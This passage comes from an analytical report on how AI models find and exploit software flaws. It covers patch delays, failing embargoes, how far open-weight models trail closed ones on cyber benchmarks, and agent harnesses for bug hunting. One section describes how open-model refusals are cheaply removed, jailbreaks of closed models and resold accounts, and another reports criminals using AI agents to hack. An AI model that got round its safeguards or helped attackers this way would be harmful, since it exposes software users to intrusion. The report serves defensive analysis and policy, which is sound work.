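A faster attacker gains little in the last two columns. With a 19-day wait, average exposure rises only from 19.9 days to 20.4 if he finishes in one hour instead of 12. If he needs 30 days, as attackers often did in Mandiant's sample, average exposure falls to about one minute, because nearly every machine has updated by then. Mozilla's 19-day wait therefore added almost no exposure when attackers were that slow, but it now accounts for nearly all of it.

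Real machines update less neatly than those in the example, and company computers can be slower. Xiao and colleagues use the timetable of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating fleets of machines, as a fairly fast case. It takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Microsoft publishes its fixes and updates together, so there is no wait for a release, but the slow rollout still leaves a gap between publication and installation.

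### Are embargoes failing?

An embargo is an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a set date, so that everyone who has to ship a fix can get ready. Researchers also often give a company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, a practice that Google's Project Zero team made popular. Anand thinks both depend on assumptions that no longer hold, including that nobody else has probably found the flaw or will find it soon. In April he reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Attackers may also have found it before he did.

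The other assumption is that the secret will last until the fix is ready. In the spring the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux suppliers for a flaw called Dirty Frag, but it lasted only hours. The Decoder attributes this to outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw independently. But *vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) cites the timeline of _SiCk, the researcher who published the flaw. He said he had seen the fix in the public code and that others had noted it before him. If he is right, the embargo failed because the developers were working on the fix in public while keeping its purpose secret.

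Some maintainers have given up on embargoes. Tarreau (2026), who develops HAProxy, a program that spreads traffic across servers, wrote that embargoes "now play against security", since users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw while maintainers wait. He removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, adds it to the code and issues a release. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers any flaw found with AI to be public by definition, as Hackaday reported in May. The maintainers of several major DNS servers, which translate web addresses, seem to agree, according to a message in Openwall's mailing list archive (2026). Speed matters outside the large projects too. KIberblick mentions that somebody scanned a proposed security fix by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml ten minutes after he made it public.

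Stanley (2026) objected in the same discussion that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone can trivially find the same flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. He still tells his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary, and to be careful about which AI services they use while preparing a fix in secret. Tarreau thinks a determined attacker could find the flaw by running a small model several times. Allard (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, went further, saying that embargoes had always been a poor idea.

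The flaws found in 2026 in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, are a harder case for people who want to abolish embargoes. A researcher at the security firm Calif found the first exploitable flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers found it the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The repair needed major changes to the language's engine and took about two months. The details stayed private until 20 October, a day before the fixes came out. Without an embargo, tens of millions of sites would have run for weeks with a publicly known flaw and no fix.

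The secrecy around the PHP flaw failed at the end, when too many people knew. The PHP team gave 18 hours' notice of the release so that operators could prepare. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, someone then accidentally published a video that demonstrated the flaw, and other people used AI to work out the rest. In Mowshowitz's *The Hackening*, Dan Lorenc, whose company was helping to test the fixes, says the company found the flaw on its own the night it heard that something was coming. It used a leading model and a prompt that asked for little more than bad vulnerabilities in PHP, then shipped its fixed version early. Based on a report from Amazon, attackers may also have had the flaw by 17 October. In November, news of a flaw in Java also leaked. Hackaday reports that Calif disclosed that flaw ahead of schedule and that the fixes followed the same afternoon.

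An embargo still seems useful while a difficult fix is being written, if few people know about the flaw. It helps much less once the fix exists, and least when the fix is two lines long and already in the public code. Snapshelf's maintainer therefore had good reason to keep quiet until 20 March, but little reason after that.

Keeping fixes secret for longer also has a drawback. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes companies that pool flaws found by AI, repair them privately, and give the repaired software to paying subscribers or approved members first. The companies say they do this because attackers can now quickly reverse-engineer a published patch. Saini objects that the security of open-source software will then depend on subscriptions and memberships. A volunteer like Snapshelf's maintainer might learn of a flaw in his program's dependencies later than a large bank does.

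### Ways to close the gap

The most direct answer is to release fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that is ready just after one release waits about seven days for the next, which in the example above still leaves the average machine exposed for eight days. Antipov reports that browsers need several days of testing before a release and that Mozilla doesn't want to slow down its repairs. Obenour (2026) wonders whether some projects will stop making releases and tell users to run the newest code. That would close the gap between a fix and its release, but users would also get the mistakes that testing would have caught.

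Organisations that install the software face the same choice between testing and speed. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that businesses used to test an update exhaustively before installing it, and no longer have the time. He compared a 1% chance that an update breaks something with an attack that could cost $50 million. If the breakage would cost $1 million, the expected loss from installing immediately is $10,000. Waiting is then worse if it raises the chance of the attack by more than 0.02 percentage points.

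Projects can also reveal less by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deploy, as Ament and colleagues advise. Snapshelf's maintainer could easily keep his two-line fix on his own computer for a week. This is harder for a project with hundreds of developers and public testing systems. Keeping a fix private also means fewer outsiders can check whether it works. Mozilla has gone back to withholding regression tests until the release. Bland descriptions alone seem to do little, since GLM-5.3 recognized the fixes despite them.

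A full attack on Firefox normally needs at least two flaws, one to run code in the process that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox that confines it. Mozilla's newest idea, which Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, is to group fixes by layer of defence, so that the periods when each group is public but not widely installed overlap less. An attacker who reads one fix would then have to find the other flaw without a hint. That is a real obstacle only if the other flaw is hard to find, and in Epoch AI's experiment GLM-5.3 found an unpublished one every time. The plan therefore works only if Mozilla's own search for such flaws goes well.

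Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. Firefox downloads them in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI favours defenders, on the assumption that they can write patches and get them to users quickly. That assumption is much weaker for home routers and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months, and weaker still for machines that their owners can update only during a fixed maintenance period.

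Xiao and colleagues would prefer to have fewer flaws to patch. One way is to rewrite important parts of a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most of the mistakes that let a program misuse memory. Browsers could benefit greatly. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counts 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, of which 97 came from the program using memory after releasing it. Among the 108 most serious, 77 were of this type. However, rewriting a browser takes years, and a memory-safe language does not prevent missing permission checks.

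Defences that make flaws harder to exploit can help sooner. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how Claude took only hours to build an exploit for Ladybird, a young open-source browser. The same exploit would fail at three points in Safari, because Safari limits which memory a corrupted object can reach, stops the program when it tries to jump to an unapproved address, and confines the process that displays pages. Chrome has equivalent defences, which may be part of why Epoch AI's attempt to exploit it failed.

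### What an exploit still lacks

Lambert's point that an exploit is only one step in an attack applies to both experiments. Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would also need to escape the browser's sandbox. Conversely, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that many of the flaws Mozilla fixed are sandbox escapes, which are useful only to someone who has already taken over the sandboxed process with another flaw. The Windows chains need an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. GLM-5.3's web page carried out more of the steps in an attack.

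An exploit that works on one machine may also fail on the next. The Java flaw affects only certain versions on certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and typically only after a server has handled about 10,000 pieces of a common kind of data. In *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron describes testing how much work such differences cause. It gave five models a working exploit for the PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a realistic copy of a website. Claude Mythos 5.1 took about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working locally but had not broken into the website after more than 20 hours, and the other two open-weight models did not complete the first stage. This result for GLM-5.3 may differ from Epoch AI's partly because Epoch AI had spent heavily on preparing its setup.

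The attacker then has to find vulnerable targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues note. The last step is to profit from it, and Hacktron thinks this deters many people, because stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell and the penalty is prison, while cryptocurrency and access to paid AI services are easy to turn into money. Daniel said that attackers have exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws, and that he sees no sign of the share rising. The number of attacks can grow even if the share doesn't. If a project publishes 700 fixes in a year instead of 100 and the share stays at 5%, attackers will exploit 35 of the flaws instead of five, and each will take them hours or days instead of months.

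## What open model weights add

Attackers could use closed models before anyone published a capable open one, so open weights add to the danger only where closed developers limit what attackers can do. An attacker who downloads the weights avoids those developers' refusals, usage records and prices, and pays only for computing, but the model is some months behind the closed ones. The attacker's gain depends on the length of that lag and on how well the closed developers' controls work in practice.

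### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the first estimate of the gap by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months. It paired each open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases.

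One of its tests has 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four experience levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best closed models four months earlier. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

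In a longer test, "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track during a long task. Nobody defends the simulated network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

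The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, reached a similar answer with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome, with the patch for each, and scores how far towards full control its exploits get. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. On this test, open-weight models had not closed the gap, contrary to what Uren (2026) wrote in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

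UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. On The Last Ones, a multi-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once given initial access. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

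GLM-5.3 followed in August and did reach that stage. Kumari reports that in September CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier, including models available only to vetted users. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate for the same model as six to seven months. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals and 291 tasks found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

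| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 |
| CAISI, September, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Length of task a model can complete | 5.7 |
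| Epoch AI, October, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI and Epoch AI may disagree about GLM-5.3 only because they count back from different dates. CAISI's four months, counted back from the model's release in August, lead to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which is also March or April when counted back from October. A gap measured from the current date grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open model.

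The pairing method is also coarse, because it can match an open model only to dates when a closed developer released something. AISI's lags of 4 and 7 months both describe GLM-5.2, which performed like a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November on the long attack. If open models are weaker at long tasks, a benchmark of short ones will overstate their ability. Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 also suggest this weakness. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

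Small choices in running a test can change the score a lot. Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. According to its notes on its own model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran ExploitBench in three revisions and counted every capability the model achieved in any of them. If a model has an independent 30% chance of reaching a stage each time, that method credits it with the stage 66% of the time. Z.ai's figures therefore can't be compared with CAISI's.

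Memory can also inflate scores. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A high score on old flaws is then weaker evidence that the model can find new ones, though an attacker may not mind if it remembers a public program.

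A gap in months is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast the best models are improving. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task they can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks 36% to 55% as long as the best model can. For the gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, the range is 23% to 41%. Open models therefore seem to have narrowed the gap in ability as well as in time. This calculation assumes a steady pace, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend by a wide margin. AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2's progress does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

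### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

By Anthropic's account, the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench 410 times, and it built a complete exploit in 50 attempts. Mythos Preview built 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. On Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The difference between four and six successes is too small to rank the two leaders, but GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, is striking.

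Anthropic also let researchers use the model the way an attacker might. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Kumari reports that the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. The $20 Chrome exploit from GLM-5.3-Flash came from the same tests.

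Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test open models before release, so it benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is powerful and badly safeguarded. But others have confirmed much of the result. Anthropic says its findings broadly match CAISI's, and Epoch AI got similar Firefox attacks from the same model without Anthropic's involvement.

The claim that GLM-5.3 roughly equals Mythos Preview is less certain. In Anthropic's runs, Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 14% of attempts, while in the joint test of Kimi K3 the best closed models exploited about half of the flaws to run code of their choice. Those models may have been newer, and the two teams may have counted success differently. But if Anthropic's set-up understated what Mythos Preview can do, GLM-5.3 would look closer to it than it is. For the risk from attackers, it matters more that a downloadable model can now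 build complete exploits at all, which doesn't depend on the comparison.

### Refusals, records and recall

Most of these tests compare open models with versions of closed models that attackers can't normally use. CAISI had the filters on the American models switched off to measure their full ability, but an attacker with an ordinary account gets the filtered version. Anthropic, for example, blocks exploit writing for ordinary users of Opus 5. An attacker who can't get past that block may be better off with an open model that is four months behind but will write the exploit. The gap in months understates what open weights add for that attacker.

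CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in up to 300 turns on ten ExploitBench tasks. A model that refuses mainly when users state bad intentions will help criminals and security testers alike. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber tasks either. Kimi K3 didn't hold back from offensive work in the joint test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's requests.

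Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove any refusals that remain. The copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic altered kept most of its general ability. CAISI tested no altered copies, so its results are a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of GLM-5.2.

Closed models' safeguards can fail too, as Far.ai's jailbreaks showed, and people have used closed models in real attacks. Saxe points to Anthropic's accounts of criminals and spies who had AI agents carry out much of their hacking. Criminals also resell access to closed models, so an attacker whose account is banned may only have to buy another. Anthropic reports that the simple techniques it used to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and some methods require access to the model's weights, which nobody outside the company has for Claude.

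Even when an attacker uses a jailbreak or resold access, the provider still has the prompts, which is how Anthropic could write those accounts. Open weights therefore add little for a skilled attacker who has a working jailbreak and doesn't fear being traced, but a good deal for one who would otherwise be blocked or scared off. Saxe thinks the biggest change will be in routine work, with criminals supervising teams of agents that break into networks, stay there and spread. For this work, being able to run a model all day without anyone watching may matter more than having the best one.

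Publication is also permanent. AISI counts this as a benefit to honest users too, because nobody can change or retire a model they have built on. If the length of task that the best models can manage keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a year-old model will handle tasks about a sixth as long as the newest can. But it will still be good enough to attack a server that nobody has updated for a year.

### Price and hardware

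Open models are cheaper to use than closed ones of similar ability, at least at list prices. In AISI's tests, one run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

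The saving hardly matters for a single attack, because both $85 and $46 are trivial next to an expert's pay for the roughly 20 hours the same network would take. It matters to someone who wants to try a thousand weak targets, because the cost falls from $85,000 to $46,000, or to about $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model got less far into the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best closed models even when it was new, so many more of the attacks would fail.

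These low prices come from hosting companies that share their machines among many customers. An attacker who uses one is again running the model on someone else's computer, and the host could keep records. To be sure of privacy, he needs his own hardware or bare processors rented from a cloud company.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, or about 750 gigabytes in total. An Nvidia H200 processor holds 141 gigabytes, so six would hold the weights and eight would leave memory for running the model, which fits Saxe's estimate. Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day for a hundred slightly older processors is about $100 a day each, so eight H200s might rent for $800 a day or somewhat more. At AISI's $46 per run, the attacker would have to do about 17 runs a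 day on them, if they could handle that many, for privacy to cost nothing extra.

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed, would need at least 20 such processors at one byte per parameter. The cost is a real obstacle for amateurs, but a ransomware gang that has carried out a few successful attacks could pay it. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, needs far less hardware, as jyn's estimate showed.

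### What a publisher can still change

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled settings, and promised to release the weights two weeks later. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying he knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The weights came out on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days ahead of schedule, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

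*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their most capable hacking models behind registration indefinitely. Z.ai trained its model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems run on Z.ai's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals. Z.ai can go on restricting the most sensitive functions of its own service, but an attacker has no reason to use that service.

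Licences do little against criminals, who can ignore them, and the terms attached to recent models are commercial anyway. GLM-5.3's licence is close to the very permissive MIT licence apart from one clause for businesses above $10 billion. Kimi K3's requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once they reach a certain size. But that agreement suggests a use for licences, because hosting companies are identifiable businesses that can be sued. A publisher could require them to check who their customers are and keep records, which would deprive criminals of the cheap and convenient way to use the model but would not affect anyone running their own copy. A licence that excluded people or purposes would breach the *Open Source Definition*, though many open-weight licences already fail to meet it.

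Changing the training has a deeper effect, since it affects what is in the weights. A developer could filter material about hacking out of the training data, but finding vulnerabilities draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer, and nobody seems to have shown that the ability to find them can be removed without making the model worse at programming. A developer can more easily leave out training aimed at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 this kind of training by letting it practise in controlled environments. Someone else could do that training afterwards, but the cost would be closer to that of Wallace and colleagues' retraining of gpt-oss than to the cost of removing refusals.

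Open models may learn some of this skill from the output of rival models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such copying may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at building exploits. If closed models refuse to write exploits for the public, open developers have few examples to copy. Closed developers' filters would then slow down open models as well as attackers, until a developer trains the skill directly, as Z.ai did.

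Outsiders can test a model before its weights are released. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. Such tests help defenders prepare, but they can't prevent anything unless some result would make the developer withhold the weights. A good test would also have to try the model with its refusals removed, as Wallace and colleagues did.

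### What a delay buys

A delay helps only if defenders use it to find flaws and get the fixes installed. Suppose a model can find a certain set of flaws, and defenders who have it take 30 days on average to find each one. Writing the fix, releasing it and getting it installed takes another 30 days. If attackers get a model of the same strength T days after the defenders, the share of those flaws that is gone by then is

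1 − e^(−(T − 30)/30)

when T is more than 30, and zero otherwise. Z.ai's 11 days give zero, because no fix reaches users in time. A lead of 60 days gives 63%, and 120 days, about the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, gives 95%.

Most of the defenders' head start therefore came from the open developers' lag rather than from Z.ai's decisions. But a short delay in publishing helps more when the lag is short. Two extra weeks raise the share from 95% to 97% when the lag is 120 days, and from 63% to 77% when it is 60 days. If the lag keeps shrinking, a publisher's decision to wait will matter more than it did in August, as long as some defenders already have an equally strong closed model.

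The real benefit of a delay is smaller for two reasons. First, any other developer can end the delay by publishing an equally good model. During the 11 days that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, the strongest open alternative was probably Kimi K3, which had not built a complete exploit on ExploitBench, so Z.ai did withhold a capability that other open models lacked. Second, only some defenders get the head start. Z.ai chose its security partners, and Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing. Snapshelf's maintainer would be in neither group. He gains from the delay if one of the partners searches his code, and otherwise he gets GLM-5.3 on the same day as the attacker.

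## What published agent toolchains add

Snapshelf's maintainer and an attacker can download GLM-5.3 on the same day and use it to answer questions about code. To search a whole program with it, they also need a harness, which they can write or download. How much a downloaded harness helps depends on how much of the result comes from the harness rather than the model. Researchers have measured this by changing the harness while keeping the same model, or the reverse.

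### What a harness does

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports how models perform without a harness. His company, AISLE, showed eight smaller models a function from the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw, and asked each model about it in a single question. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. After a reader objected, Fort also showed models the repaired function, three times each. In his results for six of them, only 6 of 18 attempts called the repaired code safe. Fort had also done much of the searching for the models by choosing the function.

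A harness has to do both jobs, finding where to look and rejecting false alarms. It usually starts by splitting the work among several agents. Niels Provos, a security engineer, describes his open-source framework, IronCurtain, in APNIC's *Finding Zero Days with Any Model* (2026). One agent keeps a journal of what the others have tried and decides which specialist to send next, but never reads the program itself. Each specialist starts fresh and reads what it needs from the journal and other files, so a long investigation doesn't overflow the model's memory.

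The harness also gives the model tools. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automatically finding and repairing flaws that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Five of the systems had agents that used debuggers, which can pause a program and show its memory, to build proofs of concept. Three of these had one agent work out how to make the program reach the suspect line and another work out how to make it fail there. Five systems passed the model's attempts that nearly worked to a fuzzer, which could vary them until one succeeded.

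IronCurtain next checks a suspect function in stages. It tests the function alone, then together with other parts of the program, and starts a complete virtual machine only for the final proof.

A reliable check also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. The security company Forescout gave eight models five attempts each to find a critical flaw in a version of OpenNDS known to have some. OpenNDS runs the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded three times, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 once each, and the other five models never did. If DeepSeek v3.2 succeeds one time in five and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have a 99% chance of finding a flaw. They would also produce about eight false reports, since two of its five runs produced one. A harness that can test the reports makes a cheap, unreliable model fairly dependable, provided that the model's success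 rate isn't zero.

### The same model in different harnesses

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) measured how much different models gain from a better harness. The study used DeepSec, an open-source harness from the web-hosting company Vercel. DeepSec picks suspicious files with a quick pattern search, has a model investigate them, and then has the same model recheck its findings in a new session. It examined about 150 files of a real program whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised reports of them.

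The researchers changed only the middle stage. In one condition, the model got a short request to look for vulnerabilities. In the other, it got detailed instructions and a map of which functions call which and where outside data flows. They ran each condition twice and weighted the findings by severity. The detailed instructions and map raised the weighted yield by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model, by 36% for GLM-5.1, and by 20% for the cheap but strong Composer-2.5. The gain for GPT-5.5 was 2%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

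These gains are relative to each model's own starting point, so they don't mean that Gemma overtook GPT-5.5. They come from one program, and the better condition changed the instructions and the map together. The 2% gain shows that GPT-5.5 found little more with the extra guidance, though it made fewer false reports. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could do without a harness, because the model had DeepSec's file selection and rechecking in both conditions.

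Vincenzo Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, reached a similar conclusion in the spring. Open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, and a good harness closed most of the gap. He also found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board, although it has the same base model as GLM-5. He concluded that the training a developer adds to a base model matters more than the model's architecture.

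Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compares tools on finding flaws that let one user access another's data by changing an identifier. The scores combine the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 with only a prompt scored 39%, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, scored 32%, and Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored 53% to 61%. Semgrep has a commercial interest in that result, and AISLE has one in Fort's view that the system matters more than the model.

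General coding agents are harnesses too, and their results differ even when they run the same model. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested GPT-5 in three of them, none built for security work, on the 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications of the XBOW benchmark. In two passes, Codex solved 70 both times, OpenCode 57 and 54, and Pi 58 and 46. Codex also cost more than twice as much per pass, so its lead came partly from using more computing. Adding security instructions to Codex didn't improve its score.

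### Different models in the same harness

Changing the model can matter far more than any of this. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which presents the Snyk VulnBench 2.0 benchmark, gave two models in DeepSec the same suspicious files, which contained 56 vulnerabilities. One model found 37 and the other found one. In Claude Code, Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that Sonnet 5 missed, and missed only two that Sonnet 5 found.

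Provos had more success when he swapped models. IronCurtain running on GLM-5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and produced a proof of concept. GLM-5.1 used about 27 million tokens per run, compared with 10 million for Claude models, because it needed more rounds to reach the same conclusion. A run cost about $30 with Sonnet or GLM-5.1 and about $150 with Opus. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow.

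IronCurtain also needed its expert author, Provos. Its first target was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised, which Provos had added to the code in 1998. The harness identified the flaw but could not prove it, and he had to steer the model to the proof by hand. He then improved the harness, which ran its next investigations without steering, although one full test still needed some guidance. People who download IronCurtain now get those improvements without needing to know how to make them.

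### Forescout's four flaws

A harness can also limit a search. Forescout found four zero-days in OpenNDS, but only two came from RAPTOR, an open framework that has Claude Code run conventional code scanners and judge their alerts.

| Flaw in OpenNDS | What found it |
|---|---|
| A stranger can run commands on the device | Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt, in one of five runs |
| A write past the end of allotted memory | RAPTOR |
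| Memory leaks that can exhaust the device within minutes | RAPTOR |
| Commands hidden in a web request | Forescout's own workflow, with added rules |

RAPTOR started with 72 alerts and rejected 66. Forescout then gave another agent a running copy of OpenNDS to test the remaining six, and that agent rejected four more. A conventional scanner had already flagged both real flaws, so the AI's main contribution was to dismiss the other 70 alerts. Any real flaw among those 70 would have gone unnoticed.

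RAPTOR missed the first flaw in the table because its scanners can't follow data from OpenNDS's main code into its shell scripts. The model had found the flaw when it read the code without the scanners. But Forescout ran the simple prompt on an older version of OpenNDS than it used for RAPTOR, with some easily found flaws removed, so the results don't show which method finds more flaws. Forescout also tried RAPTOR on only one program.

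### Do stronger models need less help?

Some results suggest that elaborate harnesses compensate for weak models and will matter less as models improve. Dhakal and colleagues found that newer GPT models did much better than older ones in the same plain Codex. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared automated penetration-testing frameworks and found that most single-agent designs did about as well on easy tasks as the best multi-agent ones. In two frameworks described as multi-agent, the extra agents never ran. Instructions can even make results worse. In the VulnBench study, Claude Code's built-in security review command found 83 of 105 vulnerabilities. With different instructions, the researchers found 93 at 63% of the cost, though they ran this comparison only once.

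Even a strong model needs a copy of the program it can run to test a guess. It also benefits from a record of what it has tried, and somebody has to limit what it can touch. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on a published penetration-testing harness, argues that scaffolding remains useful for these reasons, even when a minimal harness is enough to make the best models effective. The harness runs the agent on a separate machine from the network under test, so that the agent can't alter its own code or logs.

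As models improve, published harnesses should supply less expertise and save more setup work. For now they help users of weaker models most. SRLabs reports that a small open-weight model on a Mac laptop produced about as many findings on two applications as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, "but only with the right scaffolding". Fewer of the small model's findings may have been correct. Being able to use a local model still matters to a company that can't send its source code to a cloud provider, and to an attacker who doesn't want a provider to see what he is doing.

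### The AI Cyber Challenge releases

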